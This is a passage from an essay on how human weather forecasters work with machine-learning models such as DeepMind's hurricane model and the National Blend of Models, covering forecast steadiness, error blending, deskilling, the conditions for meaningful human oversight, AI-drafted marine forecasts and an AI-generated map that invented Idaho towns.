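The Center's forecasters also made mistakes that season. They badly underestimated how fast Hurricane Erick would strengthen before it hit southern Mexico in June. They made large errors as Humberto intensified, and wrongly predicted that Jerry would strengthen. DeepMind's model was not yet available for Erick, so it is impossible to tell whether it would have helped.

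### Steadiness and Hurricane Lowell

Forecasters also try to keep the forecast steady. Michael Brennan, the Center's director, told Meszaros that continuity is one of the main things human forecasters provide, because models can change drastically from one update to the next.

Local officials need this because evacuations take time and are hard to reverse. The Center issues hurricane watches about 48 hours before it expects damaging winds, and warnings about 36 hours before. Suppose the forecast track crosses a county 60 hours before the winds are due, misses it at 54 hours and crosses it again at 48. Officials who respond to every change will order an evacuation, cancel it and order it again, and some residents may ignore the second order. Waiting for the forecast to settle would leave 12 fewer hours to evacuate.

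In early September 2026, Hurricane Lowell passed close to Kauaʻi and Niʻihau, the westernmost main islands of Hawaii. In the 72 hours before its closest approach, its track shifted well to the east and put both islands at risk of a direct hit. Local 10 reports that DeepMind's model had much smaller track errors for Lowell than the official forecast or any other model. But the model's predicted track jumped around before it settled on the eastward shift, while the official forecast track moved steadily east.

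Franklin thought the official forecast had "homed in" on Lowell's track faster than the model and with more consistent timing. This is compatible with the model's smaller average error, which covers every forecast for every hour of the storm's life. Franklin was looking at successive forecasts for the time when Lowell would be closest to Hawaii, which were the ones that mattered to an emergency manager on Kauaʻi.

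A steady forecast is less accurate when the weather outlook has really changed. A simple rule for cautious updating shows why:

new forecast = old forecast + k × (latest model run − old forecast).

With k = 0.5, the forecaster moves the official forecast halfway towards each new run. If the storm's expected track has shifted by 100 kilometres, the official forecast is 50 kilometres behind after the first run, 25 after the second and 12.5 after the third, by which time the Center has lost 12 hours. But if the first run was a false jump and the second returns to the old track, the official forecast is then 25 kilometres off and has never moved by more than 50.

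The National Hurricane Center shifted its track for Hurricane Isaias cautiously in October 2026. DeepMind's model had pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start, while conventional models first favoured a landfall much farther west. EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026) reports that on the morning of 7 October the Center moved its track east but kept it west of both DeepMind's and HCCA's. Isaias came ashore near Destin, in the western Panhandle, on the evening of 9 October. The cautious track did not necessarily delay the alerts, because the Center cited the faster, stronger forecasts on the eastern side when it issued coastal watches on the morning of 7 October.

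Forecasters seem to have lost little accuracy relative to older guidance by keeping their forecasts steady. From 2023 to 2025, the official Atlantic track forecasts for four and five days ahead changed less from one forecast to the next than those of the main physics-based models and HCCA, and were also more accurate. Forecasters probably give up some accuracy for steadiness compared with DeepMind's model, but the published scores don't show how much of the model's lead comes from forecasters' cautious updating and how much from its better predictions.

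A program could also apply the updating rule to DeepMind's output. If the model's jumps are mostly random, the smoothed track would be steadier and perhaps more accurate. The Center's report does not include a smoothed version of the model, which would be the equivalent of the crude rule that beat Carlsen. Forecasters add value through steadiness only if they can tell real shifts from false ones better than the rule can. They might do so when an aircraft has just measured the winds around the storm.

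### When a less accurate forecaster still helps

A forecaster who is less accurate than the model can still improve it if the two make different mistakes. Suppose the model's typical error is m, the forecaster's is h, and neither errs regularly in one direction. The correlation between their errors, r, is 1 if they always miss in the same way and 0 if their errors are unrelated. A blend that gives the forecaster a weight w, and the model the rest, has an error variance (the square of its typical error) of

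w²h² + (1 − w)²m² + 2w(1 − w)rmh.

The weight that makes this as small as possible is

w = (m² − rmh) / (m² + h² − 2rmh),

and the variance of the best blend is then

m²h²(1 − r²) / (m² + h² − 2rmh).

The table gives the result for a model with a typical error of 100 kilometres and a forecaster with a typical error of 120.

| Correlation of errors | Best weight for the forecaster | Typical error of the blend (km) |
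|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 76.8 |
| 0.5 | 32% | 93.3 |
| 0.8 | 8% | 99.8 |
| 0.83 | 0% | 100.0 |

Suppose a forecaster's typical error, h, is 20% larger than the model's, m. The best weight to give the forecaster when combining the two forecasts falls to zero when the correlation between their errors, r, reaches m/h, or about 0.83. Above that, moving the model's forecast towards the forecaster's makes it worse. The forecaster therefore helps a lot if the two sets of errors are only loosely related, but hardly at all if they are closely related.

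In 2025, m/h was about 0.82 for Atlantic tracks 72 hours ahead and about 0.73 for eastern Pacific tracks 96 hours ahead. In each case, a blend of the official forecast and the model would have beaten the model if the correlation between their errors was below m/h. The Center's report doesn't give the correlation. It is probably high, because forecasters and the model start from many of the same observations and the forecasters also look at the model's output.

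The official forecast is already a blend of this kind, made by judgement instead of a formula. Since it had larger track errors than DeepMind's model alone, forecasters must have given the model too little weight, at least in hindsight. This was reasonable caution about a new tool in 2025, but it is harder to justify in 2026, when they had a full season's results. Some of the gap may still come from forecasters keeping the official forecast steady. The developers had also improved the model by 2026, increasing its ensemble from 50 runs to 1,000.

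Blending can be automated too. HCCA weights models by their past performance and corrects their usual errors. In 2025 its Atlantic track forecasts were slightly less accurate than the official ones at most ranges, but up to early September 2026 it had the best intensity forecasts of all. Its weakness is that it needs a record to learn from. Lowry told Meszaros that developers can update machine-learning models within months or even weeks, which could make last season's weights out of date. A forecaster who knows what has changed may be able to adjust sooner.

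The formula also shows a problem with judging forecasters only by their errors. A forecaster who drifts towards the model's answer will score better, because h gets closer to m. But r also rises towards 1, and the forecaster then adds nothing to the model's forecast. A colleague who scored slightly worse but noticed something the model had missed would be more useful to the service.

Some human contributions do not show up in these scores. In September 2025, hurricanes Humberto and Imelda were so close together that each could affect the other's path, and the models predicted different paths for Imelda. The Center sent a research jet to fly around both storms on the same flight, which Reinhart said it had never tried before. The measurements went into the models, so any improvement in the official forecast would have come partly from better guidance. A skill score that uses that guidance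 as its baseline leaves out that part of the improvement, even though it came from people's decision to make the flight.

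## Deskilling and overreliance

Many meteorologists fear that good guidance lets forecasters' skills decay, so they drift towards the model's answer. Meteorologists usually call this deskilling, but it can take four different forms.

A coastal airport might have a forecaster with 20 years' experience who used to judge from the evening weather balloon and the sea temperature whether fog would form by dawn. She stopped when good automatic guidance arrived and has since lost the skill, so she is now slow and often wrong. A colleague who joined last year never acquired it, because he has only ever edited the automatic forecast.

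Overreliance means accepting guidance when the available evidence should have prompted a correction. For example, a skilled forecaster may see on satellite that a fog bank is arriving two hours ahead of the guidance, but leave the forecast alone because the guidance is usually right. The job itself may also change. If an airport takes its fog forecast straight from the computer and asks the forecaster only which flights to delay, nobody needs to know how to forecast fog unless the computer fails.

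Taking the guidance away for a few weeks would help tell these cases apart. The overreliant forecaster would forecast well immediately, the one out of practice would gradually recover, and the newcomer would need teaching.

A bad forecast that matches the models shows overreliance only if forecasters had evidence at the time that should have made them doubt the models. Green's *Review of the Well-Collaborated but Poorly-Forecasted Weather Event of Late January 2009* describes a storm for which the main US model and ECMWF's both indicated as much as 2 to 4 inches of rain over the mountains of Arizona. The forecast mattered because the reservoirs on the Salt River were nearly full. The forecasters coordinated well but forecast the event poorly, which alone does not show that they relied too much on the models.

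### Seventy years of warnings

The first computer forecasts, in the 1950s, made meteorologists fear for their jobs. Harper (2009), in *Will meteorologists lose their jobs?*, writes that they expected fewer openings and thought the US Weather Bureau might cut posts to save money. The fear also led forecasters to resist using the computer's charts. But forecasters stayed, and the charts they made with the computer's help improved sharply after 1958.

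Leonard Snellman, who headed scientific services in the Bureau's western region, was optimistic about the next decade in *Man-Machine Mix in Applied Weather Forecasting in the 1970's* (Snellman, 1969). He predicted that computers would soon produce nearly all the national centre's guidance but take over only a modest share of the work at local offices. He expected local forecasters to gradually stop evaluating the centre's predictions and instead accept them and adapt them for the public, pilots and fire crews.

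Automation reached the local offices faster than Snellman expected. From 1972 the service routinely issued Model Output Statistics (MOS), which converted a physics-based model's output into forecasts for individual towns and airports. By 1977 forecasters were accepting guidance much as he had predicted. In *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance*, Snellman (1977) complained that a forecaster could accept the guidance, "put this into words, and go home" without using any meteorological knowledge. He called this "meteorological cancer" because it was slowly spreading. He predicted that official forecasts would become significantly worse if managers squeezed forecasters out of the process or failed to motivate them.

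His evidence that this had begun was weak, as he partly acknowledged. The national centre's 30-hour pressure charts, which forecasters edited by hand, had stopped improving after 1969. This might have been because forecasters were contributing less, but the underlying model had not improved much either. Official forecasts kept improving over the following decades, and those for eastern Pacific hurricane tracks set accuracy records as recently as 2025. This does not quite refute Snellman, because forecasters stayed in the process and he was predicting what would happen if they left.

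Doswell, Lemon and Maddox (1981), in *Forecaster Training*, also expected forecasters' skills to erode, and blamed much of this on poor training. They cited the head of one forecast office, Augulis, who found new forecasters keen but inexperienced. He thought it natural for them to accept the national centre's product more often than not. Their training mostly taught them to follow the office routine and meet deadlines, and decreased once they could. There was similar concern in Canada, where the Pacific Weather Centre set up an experimental office to forecast for two weeks without numerical models (Baerg, Neil and Lauze, 1983, *Experiment in forecasting without numerical models*).

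In *The Possible Future Role of Humans in Weather Forecasting*, an essay based on figures from 1993, Brooks saw a significant probability that within 20 years people would have no role in forecasting except presentation. That has not happened, and forecasters still handle official forecasts.

*The Future of Humans in an Increasingly Automated Forecast Process* (Stuart, Market and colleagues, 2006) summarised a forum of up to 200 people. Forecasters at the forum said that producing graphics and text could take more of a shift than working out what the atmosphere was doing. The forum expected forecasters to become communicators and interpreters, and it expected only modest further gains in accuracy. The first prediction has held up well, and several forecasters told Wirz and colleagues much the same. The second now looks too cautious, given the results of machine-learning hurricane models.

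Stuart, Hartfield and colleagues (2022), in *The Evolving Role of Humans in Weather Prediction and Communication*, asked whether editing an automated forecast is really forecasting. They expected that as guidance improved, forecasters would edit it only for high-impact events, but that people would remain essential for communication and advice. Learned global models are still too new for anyone to judge this expectation.

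Forecasters' jobs changed mostly as predicted, but the predictions of mass replacement were wrong, at least on timing. It is harder to check whether forecasters lost skill, as some predicted, because hardly anyone measured how well they could forecast without the guidance.

### How better guidance could weaken judgement

The argument behind these warnings has five steps, and the evidence is much better for the early ones.

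| Step | Evidence among forecasters |
|---|---|
| Guidance gets better | Observed |
| Forecasters find fewer useful corrections to make | Observed |
| They get less practice and less feedback | Reported by forecasters and managers, but not measured |
| Their independent judgement weakens | Inferred |
| Their errors increasingly follow the model's | Inferred |

Snellman's 1969 paper already showed that as the national centre's model improved, forecasters improved on its pressure charts less and less. In 1993, US statistical guidance was within 5°F (about 3°C) of the observed high or low temperature 85% of the time, and within 10°F more than 98% of the time. Brooks calculated that this gave a forecaster the chance to make a big difference on perhaps 14 of the 730 highs and lows that an office forecasts for one place in a year.

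If five forecasters share the desk equally, each gets about three of those chances a year, which gives them little practice and even less feedback. A forecaster who made the right call in 70% of such cases would need about 24 of them, or eight years, to build a record clearly better than coin-tossing. A forecaster whose skill was declining would take just as long to find out.

Forecasters who practise to improve their average score can also learn the wrong skill, because they will get good at small adjustments. Brooks imagined one forecaster who moved the guidance by 1°F in the right direction whenever it was wrong, and another who changed it only when it was more than 10°F out, and then got the temperature exactly right. On the 1993 figures, the first cut the usual error score by 17.4% and the second by only 11.1%. Yet only the second forecaster's changes were of practical use, because they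 removed every disastrous forecast.

Forecasters can rely too much on guidance without having lost any skill. Snellman wrote that managers usually criticised forecasters who departed from guidance and were wrong, but seldom praised those who did so and were right. Suppose a forecaster is 70% sure that a change would help, and a wrong change brings three times as much blame as a right one brings credit. The expected result for the forecaster is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the safe choice is to leave the guidance unchanged, even though the change would probably help the public.

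The last step, in which forecasters' errors follow the model's, matters because blending two forecasts adds little accuracy when they share the same errors. A weather service could check for this by tracking the correlation between the two sets of errors from year to year, but the correlation would also rise if forecasters sensibly gave more weight to a better model. To detect overreliance, the service would have to identify cases in which observations contradicted the model before the forecast went out, and count how often forecasters responded to those observations.

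### What forecasters did when somebody tested them

Snellman's region ran one of the few programmes that tried to reverse the trend. By the mid-1970s, figures circulating in the service suggested that forecasters were not significantly better than model output statistics (MOS) at predicting rain a day or more ahead, and some managers wanted them to forecast only the first few hours. From December 1975, the region scored each office's rain probabilities against MOS every week and ranked the offices by how much they improved on it.

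The gap between forecasters and MOS had been narrowing since 1972. It widened in the first winter of the programme, and in the later parts of the forecast, out to about 40 hours, forecasters beat the guidance by more than ever. A weekly league table could not have brought their skill back within months if they had lost it. One winter is a short test, and Snellman was promoting the programme, but the result looks much more like overreliance or low motivation than lost ability.

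The region also compared forecasts for 16 airports between March and September 1976. Forecasters correctly predicted 28% of the occasions when the cloud base was below 1,000 feet, compared with 11% for MOS. For visibility below three miles, forecasters caught about a third and MOS 13%. Yet the two were about equal on the service's standard score. A manager who looked only at that score would have concluded that forecasters added nothing, even though they did better than MOS in the conditions that matter most to pilots.

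The best direct evidence comes from an experiment at the Canadian storm prediction centre where Carlsen later tested himself against the automatic forecast. In *Project Phoenix* (McCarthy, Purcell and Ball, 2007), three forecasters worked for two weeks in early 2001 with radar, satellite images, surface reports and weather balloon data, but no model output except the text of the automatic forecast. Their forecasts for the Prairie provinces were significantly better than both the automatic and the official ones, even though the official forecasters could use all the models.

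The centre repeated the experiment a few months later with the same result, then ran a one-week version with more than a dozen other groups. Every group's forecasts were much better than the automatic forecast and at least slightly better than the official one. One group consisted of senior staff and another of recent graduates.

Since forecasters did better with less guidance after so little time, they had probably kept their skills but were not fully using them on ordinary shifts. The model charts may have misled them, or taken up time they could have spent on observations. The Phoenix teams also knew they were being compared with their colleagues, which may have made them try harder.

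The result applies only to short-range forecasts, where fresh observations help most. At three to five days, a crude rule beat Carlsen, so withholding models at that range would probably do harm. Canadian forecasters were also unusually well trained. According to Brooks, their service used to give recruits a year of intensive training, which about a third of them failed, while he called the training of new US forecasters "shameful". A service whose newcomers had never learned to analyse a weather map might not get the same result from a week without models.

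### Evidence from colonoscopy

Medicine has a more precise measurement of what happens when people work with AI and then without it. Doctors performing a colonoscopy look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and some now use software that marks suspicious areas. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without the software in the three months before it was introduced and in the three months after.

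*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the software arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. Given the statistical uncertainty, the fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so a different mix of patients or a seasonal change could explain some of it.

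The fall may also have mattered less than it appears. The Hospitalist reports that the rate fell at all four centres, though by very different amounts. But among patients with at least one adenoma, the average number of advanced ones rose from 0.22 to 0.28. Combining these averages with the rates for the two periods gives about six advanced adenomas per 100 colonoscopies in both, so the doctors seem to have missed mainly the less advanced growths.

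Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose an ability. They may instead have got used to the software showing them where to look, and searched less actively without it. A forecaster who waits for guidance before looking at satellite images could develop the same habit.

However, a forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, whereas a doctor may never learn about a missed adenoma. Doctors in the colonoscopy study also sometimes worked without the software, while forecasters almost always have guidance and need to notice when it is wrong. The study did not test that skill. It makes the early steps towards deskilling more believable, but it can't be used to estimate how much skill a forecaster would lose.

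A small medical study suggests that automated tools may help newcomers learn rather than erode their skills. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later work of six doctors and found better quality measures among those who had trained with detection software. Six people are too few to settle much, but the result is plausible because software that marks each growth also shows trainees what to look for. A weather model that forecasts heavy rain without a visible cause gives trainee forecasters less to learn from.

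### Does the loss matter if forecasts keep improving?

Official forecasts got better through decades of automation, which is the usual reply to Snellman and what matters to the public most of the time. This does not show that forecasters kept their skills. Suppose the guidance misses the temperature by 4 degrees on average and forecasters cut this to 3.5. Years later the guidance misses by 2 degrees, and forecasters no longer improve it. The official forecast's average error has fallen by 1.5 degrees, even though forecasters now add nothing to its accuracy.

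Relying on guidance makes ordinary shifts easier, but the service loses its protection against the worst errors if its forecasters could otherwise have improved on the guidance when it failed. If they could not have, the only loss is some job satisfaction. Brooks thought a loss of protection likely, because the models of the time did worst in complicated weather, when forecasters had to fall back on their own knowledge. Snellman asked whether a forecaster who just accepts guidance until a critical situation arises can be expected to perform well in it, and compared such a forecaster to an athlete who never practises before a big game.

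A second reply is that forecasters are exchanging old skills for new ones, such as explaining a 30% risk to the official who must decide whether to close a bridge. This is difficult, and forecasters who do it well may save more lives than those who make the forecast of tomorrow's high a degree more accurate. But the two kinds of skill are hard to separate, because the official will ask how much worse the storm could get, and a forecaster who can only repeat the model's range has no answer if that range looks wrong.

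The exchange is riskier for newcomers. In *Navigating Through Turbulence*, an essay on early careers in weather and climate science, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn that AI may take over routine forecasting and first-pass analysis, which used to be entry-level work. They are optimistic overall because they expect demand for people who can judge whether a result is physically defensible and recognise when a model is confidently wrong. But today's senior forecasters developed much of that judgement by doing the routine work. Universities and employers would have to teach it another way, and the essay argues that weak physical intuition is hard to fix after a degree.

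Forecasters can also maintain their skills through deliberate practice. Project Phoenix became a training programme, and *The V-nix pilot* (Doyle, 2014) describes a later Canadian trial that built on its emphasis on diagnosing the weather. One simple exercise would be to write a short forecast from observations alone before opening the model charts, then score both. J. S. Sawyer, a retired British meteorologist, regretted in a letter to Snellman that the daily discussions around the weather map had stopped. He wondered whether forecasters who learned the theory in a classroom gained the same insight as those who had talked it over every day. But practice takes staff time, and managers who introduced automation to save time may be reluctant to allow it.

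### Are learned models different from earlier automation?

Learned models mostly continue what MOS began. MOS gave forecasters a finished number that was usually hard to beat, and Brooks was already calling small adjustments to it a waste of time. Learned models leave even fewer useful corrections to make, which strengthens the same deskilling mechanism without changing it. Forecasters can also err by ignoring good guidance. In some cases, such as Atlantic hurricane tracks up to four days ahead in 2025, copying the model would have been the better policy.

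The greater change may be in what forecasters can learn from a model's mistakes. With physics-based models, an impossible combination of fields meant that something had gone badly wrong. Martin and Lin observe that forecasters using learned models have to become more tolerant of such output. A forecaster who learns to ignore odd humidity patterns because they are usually harmless may also ignore one that matters. Practice on older models would not prepare someone for this, and the right lesson may differ from one learned model to the next.

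Experience with a machine-learning model also goes out of date faster than experience with a physics-based model, which changes with upgrades too, but usually more slowly. A forecaster might spend two winters learning that a model brings cold air south too slowly, and then the developers might retrain it and remove that fault or replace it with a different one. Skill in reading the atmosphere lasts longer than knowledge of a particular model's errors, so forecasters who have mainly learned those errors stand to lose more when models change faster.

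## In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

A forecaster's skill protects the public only if the forecaster has a chance to use it. Forecasters are in the loop if nothing goes out until a person has approved or edited it. They are on the loop if forecasts go out automatically while a person watches and can intervene. They are out of the loop if nobody acts before the forecast goes out. If a forecaster who is in the loop leaves the desk for an hour, the forecast is late, but if the forecaster is on the loop, it goes out on time without being checked.

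The US National Weather Service uses all three positions.

| Product | What a person does before it goes out | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricane advisory | A specialist writes the forecast | In the loop |
| Local forecast text that a program composes from a grid of values | A forecaster can check and edit the text if necessary | On the loop |
| Hourly output of the National Blend of Models | Nothing | Out of the loop |

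The middle row follows a National Weather Service directive on local forecast databases. The Blend, a statistical mix of output from many models, is guidance, not an official forecast, but anyone can download it.

Some products fall between these positions. According to *An Overview of the National Blend of Models (NBM)* (Manikin and Rudack, 2026), the Blend is now the service's gridded forecast for the contiguous United States four to seven days ahead. The national Weather Prediction Center makes only minor edits, in consultation with local offices. A person is formally in the loop, but most of the numbers go out as the program computed them. For the first three days, local offices start from the Blend and make their own edits, though the service plans to pursue a national process for those days too.

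### Choices people make before the forecast

Even a forecast that no forecaster sees depends on human decisions. For temperature and wind, the Blend's software corrects each model for its errors over roughly the past 60 to 120 days and gives more weight to models that have done well lately. For visibility, snow accumulation and the chance of rain, the developers don't have good enough records of past conditions to do this. Forecasters and researchers therefore chose fixed weights, in decisions that Manikin and Rudack call "very subjective". People also decided to add two learned models, AIFS and AIGFS, in the May 2026 upgrade, which NOAA's *National Blend of Models (NBM) Upgraded to Version 5.0* (2026) describes.

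A poor choice at this stage can affect the whole country. Suppose a model ran 3°C too cool through late winter and spring, so the program adds 3°C to its forecasts. When the first heatwave arrives, the model correctly predicts 35°C and the program raises this to 38°C. Manikin and Rudack show the Blend making this kind of error. The National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-70* (2026) announced a fix at the end of July, which gave older days less weight and removed an Australian model from the temperature correction. Only the developers could change the method, although a local forecaster could have corrected the temperature for one town on one day.

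Someone also has to choose the threshold for a warning. Suppose a port can secure its cranes for £10,000, and a gale that catches them unsecured does £100,000 of damage. If p is the probability of a gale, securing the cranes is cheaper on average when

10,000 < p × 100,000, so when p > 0.1.

If a program alerts the port only when the forecast probability reaches 0.3, the port will leave its cranes unsecured on many days when it should secure them, even if every probability is accurate. A forecaster on shift who checks the probabilities will find no error.

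Forecasters can contribute to these decisions. The Met Office has a central team of experienced meteorologists who advise on updates to model output. Stuart and colleagues consider a future, some decades away, in which people mainly develop algorithms, verify forecasts and deal with users. They expect forecasters to stay more involved than that.

### Five conditions for meaningful oversight

Oversight is meaningful if the person can detect an error and correct it. To do this, the person needs information that could reveal the error, the skill to recognise it, enough time, the authority to change the forecast, and an independent alternative to compare it with.

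In July 2014 The Weather Company, a private American forecaster, moved its forecasters from in the loop to what it calls "over the loop", which is the same as on the loop. *A Human Over the Loop Forecast Paradigm at The Weather Company (TWC)* (Rose, Eck and colleagues, 2015) describes a system in which the automatic forecast goes out without waiting for a forecaster. Forecasters draw areas on a map and attach rules to them, for example that no snow will settle below 800 feet before evening, and the program applies the rules whenever someone requests a forecast. A year later the company surveyed its forecasters in Atlanta. It got only a handful of answers to each question, but they are unusually frank.

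The forecasters could look up the latest forecast for any single place within seconds, but a map took 20 to 30 minutes to update, and sometimes over an hour. They searched for errors by clicking on one point after another. One forecaster described "flying blind" on cloud and temperature. If no forecaster had clicked on a particular valley, customers could see a bad forecast for it before the forecasters did.

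Catching a model's errors takes skill. One forecaster thought the models were hopeless at lake-effect snow, which forms when cold air crosses warmer water. Someone who had never learned how this snow forms would have no reason to question a dry forecast for the downwind shore, however good the maps were.

In thunderstorm season, the forecast chance of rain at one place could go from 80% to 20% and then to 60% as new model runs arrived. Forecasters said they couldn't keep up with the changes. If a correction takes half an hour, it comes too late for a storm that arrives in 20 minutes.

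One forecaster reported that their company discouraged or even forbade some corrections because they spoiled the look of its maps, even though the corrections usually made the forecast much better. A forecaster without the authority to make such corrections can find an error and know the right answer, but the public still gets the wrong forecast.

A second forecast can draw attention to an error and suggest a correction, as long as it does not share the error. The Met Office's *What do meteorologists do?* describes its forecasters comparing models from several countries' centres. The Blend is a less independent check on AIFS than it was, because AIFS is now one of its inputs. Suppose AIFS forecasts 36°C, the other models average 30°C, and AIFS has a quarter of the weight. The Blend then gives 31.5°C, so a forecaster comparing it with AIFS sees a gap of 4.5 degrees, although the other models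 average 6 degrees below AIFS.

A weakness in one condition limits what the others can achieve. Suppose forecasters have information that reveals the error in 90% of bad forecasts, recognise the error in 80% of those cases, have time to act in 70% of the cases they recognise, and have the authority to make 90% of the changes they want. They will correct only about 45% of the bad forecasts (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9), even though each rate is at least 70%.

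### Hurricane advisories and local forecasts

Hurricane advisories come closest to meeting all five conditions. The National Hurricane Center's specialists have satellite and aircraft measurements, a range of physics-based and machine-learning models, hours between full forecasts, and final authority over the forecast. They can still give a good model too little weight, as their 2025 track errors suggest.

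Their judgement now also feeds an automatic product, the Blend. In a 33-hour forecast for Hurricane Melissa, whose winds reached 160 knots, the old version of the Blend had no wind above 40 knots. The version introduced in May 2026 uses wind data from the Hurricane Center, and Manikin and Rudack show a much better forecast for the same case. But because the Blend's hurricane winds now come partly from the official forecast, they are no longer an independent check on it.

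Local forecasters also have radar, knowledge of the area and the authority to change the forecast, but they may be short of time. According to a training course by UCAR, a consortium of American universities, they sometimes spend up to four hours refining the grids, and neighboring offices' forecasts often fail to match at the boundary between their areas. The forecast high might drop by three degrees across that boundary only because a different forecaster prepared it.

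The Blend was meant to give every office a common starting point, and it may also be more accurate than the forecasts that offices produce by editing it. Ruth, Myrick and Peroutka (2016), in *Developing the National Blend of Models for National Weather Service Operations*, found that an early version generally beat the official grids. But they scored both against the same analysis they had used to tune the Blend. If that analysis is one degree too warm in a valley, a Blend tuned to run one degree too warm there gets a perfect score, while a forecaster who matches the thermometer is scored as one degree off.

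Forecasters have also had to deal with inconsistent forecasts from the Blend. In one case it forecast more than six inches of rain over sizeable areas, but everywhere put the chance of more than five inches below 50%. In a snow forecast, the Blend's single "most likely" total was above the 99th percentile of its own range at 777 of 8,309 sites. An emergency manager who saw both numbers would reasonably ask which to believe. The new version takes most single values from the same distribution as the probabilities, which removes most of the confusion and gives forecasters more time to consider whether the distribution is right.

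### Letting a program choose where forecasters look

In *Towards a Future Forecast Process*, Met Office meteorologist Ramsdale (2024) starts from a different problem: forecasters have too much information. He writes that they still work much as they did decades ago, moving from the broad weather pattern down to local detail, while the amount of data has grown enormously. Under pressure, they may fall back on familiar charts instead of the most useful ones. He proposes that machine learning highlight possible hazards and recommend times, places or tools to examine, with forecasters still making the final decision.

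This could improve three of the conditions. Forecasters would have more time and see more of the relevant information, and they might compare models they would not otherwise have opened. But they might also stop looking anywhere else. Even a forecaster who approves every warning would then be out of the loop for hazards the program fails to highlight.

The research used an archive of past severe weather warnings and coarse weather data. A program trained to reproduce those warnings would learn which situations forecasters had warned about. If forecasters had failed to warn of a certain kind of flood, those days would appear quiet in the archive, and the program might learn not to highlight similar days. Training it on damage reports or observed rainfall as well would reduce this problem.

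Forecasters can also reserve part of each shift to search for dangerous weather themselves. Suppose a region has 40 dangerous events a year. The program highlights 36 of them, and forecasters would find 34 unaided. If forecasters check only what the program highlights, they will miss at least four. If they also search for themselves, and their misses are unrelated to the program's, they will miss an average of 0.6 a year (40 × 0.10 × 0.15). The benefit shrinks if forecasters and the program tend to miss the same events, which is likely when the program was trained on forecasters' warnings.

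### Drafting the Shipping Forecast

The Met Office is also experimenting with programs that write the first draft. Its Shipping Forecast describes wind, sea state, weather and visibility for 31 sea areas over the next 24 hours, in a small fixed vocabulary. According to the Met Office's *Smarter forecasts, safer seas*, forecasters begin by adapting the previous forecast, which is always six hours out of date. A prototype now writes a complete draft from the latest model data. In trials, its text was as accurate as the forecasters'.

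So forecasters already edit a draft, and the new one would at least be more current. But in 2024 the forecasters' own wind speeds were exactly right 82% of the time. A draft equally accurate on wind would be wrong in five or six of the 31 areas, and the forecaster would have to find and fix those without introducing errors in the rest. Updating an old forecast forces the forecaster to consider what has changed, whereas a complete and plausible new draft is easier to approve without checking.

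In a separate six-week trial with Amazon Web Services, the Met Office tested two ways of writing forecasts with generative AI (Steele, Man and colleagues, 2025, *The promising potential of vision language models for the generation of textual weather forecasts*). In the first, a language model wrote the forecast from a written summary of the weather-model data. In the second, a vision language model, which can take in images as well as text, received the data as one- or two-second videos with one frame for each hour of the day. The team trained the vision model on about 1,500 pairs of videos and past bulletins from one winter.

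They scored each draft on how closely its words matched the forecaster's, counting both missing and extra words. The language model scored 62% and the vision model 52%. The test was strict because it counted synonyms as errors, but a draft could still score well if the forecaster was wrong, or if a single wrong word made it predict a breeze instead of a gale.

The vision model's errors would be hard for a person to check. On visibility, 89% of the words it wrote matched the forecaster's, but it produced only half of the forecaster's words, and on wind only about a third. A forecaster reading such a draft might agree with nearly everything in it and not notice that a spell of fog was missing. The model also scored better on most elements when the team trained it for longer than usual, partly because it memorised exact phrases and its wording became more confident. Confident wording doesn't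 help a forecaster see which parts of a draft are doubtful.

One remedy is to have forecasters note the main hazards before they read the draft. That would use up some of the time the draft saves, but the potential saving is large. AWS's *Met Office case study* puts the work on some key marine warning services at about 2,920 hours a year, or eight hours a day, and the Met Office produces nearly 300 text products. The Met Office says it has no current plans to use AI to write the operational Shipping Forecast, and that any AI it adopts would complement its meteorologists.

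### Forecasts on a phone

A phone app can show a learned model's forecast for a town without any forecaster having seen it. The Blend is public and now includes learned models, so an app that uses it passes on a partly learned forecast. Users are unlikely to know this, or to know whether anyone has checked the forecast.

People oversee some automatic app forecasts. Lidrbauch (2020), in *Humans over the Forecast Loop at The Weather Company, an IBM Business*, explains that the company offers forecasts for more than two billion locations and updates its models hourly or more often, so it cannot delay publication for a person. Its forecasters can still apply a rule to a whole region at once. A forecaster may have noticed that the snow forecast for a whole county was too high, even if nobody has looked at the forecast for a particular street.

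If an app passes on model output without such an arrangement, none of the five conditions holds before the forecast reaches the user. Developers can check its accuracy afterwards and correct regular errors, which is enough for deciding whether to take an umbrella. The only immediate check is the user looking out of the window, which doesn't help with a storm 12 hours away.

### The invented towns of Idaho

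In early 2026, the National Weather Service office in Missoula, Montana, posted a wind forecast for Camas Prairie in Idaho on social media. The map included two towns that don't exist. It gave "Orangeotild" a 10% chance of high winds and showed that "Whata Bod", just to the south, would miss the stronger gusts. In *‘Whata Bod’*, a Washington Post report, Mellen found other misspelled and misplaced names on the map.

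The agency confirmed that a local office had used generative AI to make the base map. The error came from an image generator and is not evidence about the accuracy of learned weather models. The office published the post on a Saturday and deleted it on the Monday, the day the newspaper asked about it. The agency said the map "was quickly corrected". Gizmodo's *NWS AI-Generated Weather Predictions Are Making Up New Towns* reported that the replacement also appeared to be AI-generated, though it had fewer errors.

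The office published the map under its own name, so a person was at least nominally in the loop. It seems that all five conditions for catching an error could have been met, but someone still had to look for one. The errors were visible on the map, and spotting them took some knowledge of local geography but no meteorology. The forecast was for fairly mild winds, so there was probably no emergency to rush the post. The office could change its own post, and any ordinary map would have served as an independent alternative.

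Whoever prepared the post may have checked the wind forecast but not thought to check the town names, because ordinary mapping software does not invent towns. Claire Wardle, who studies misinformation at Cornell University, told Mellen that people not trained to double-check such details will not realise they are making a mistake. Forecasters used to older tools can therefore focus on the wrong part of the product when they check it.

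John Sokich, who worked at the service for 45 years, said its policy is to label experimental products and thought the missing label was an oversight. A label would have warned readers but left the towns on the map. Checking every place name against an official list would have caught them, and a program can do that more reliably than a tired person. It would be better still to draw the map with ordinary software, which takes its names from such a list.

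### Should routine forecasts go out without a forecaster?

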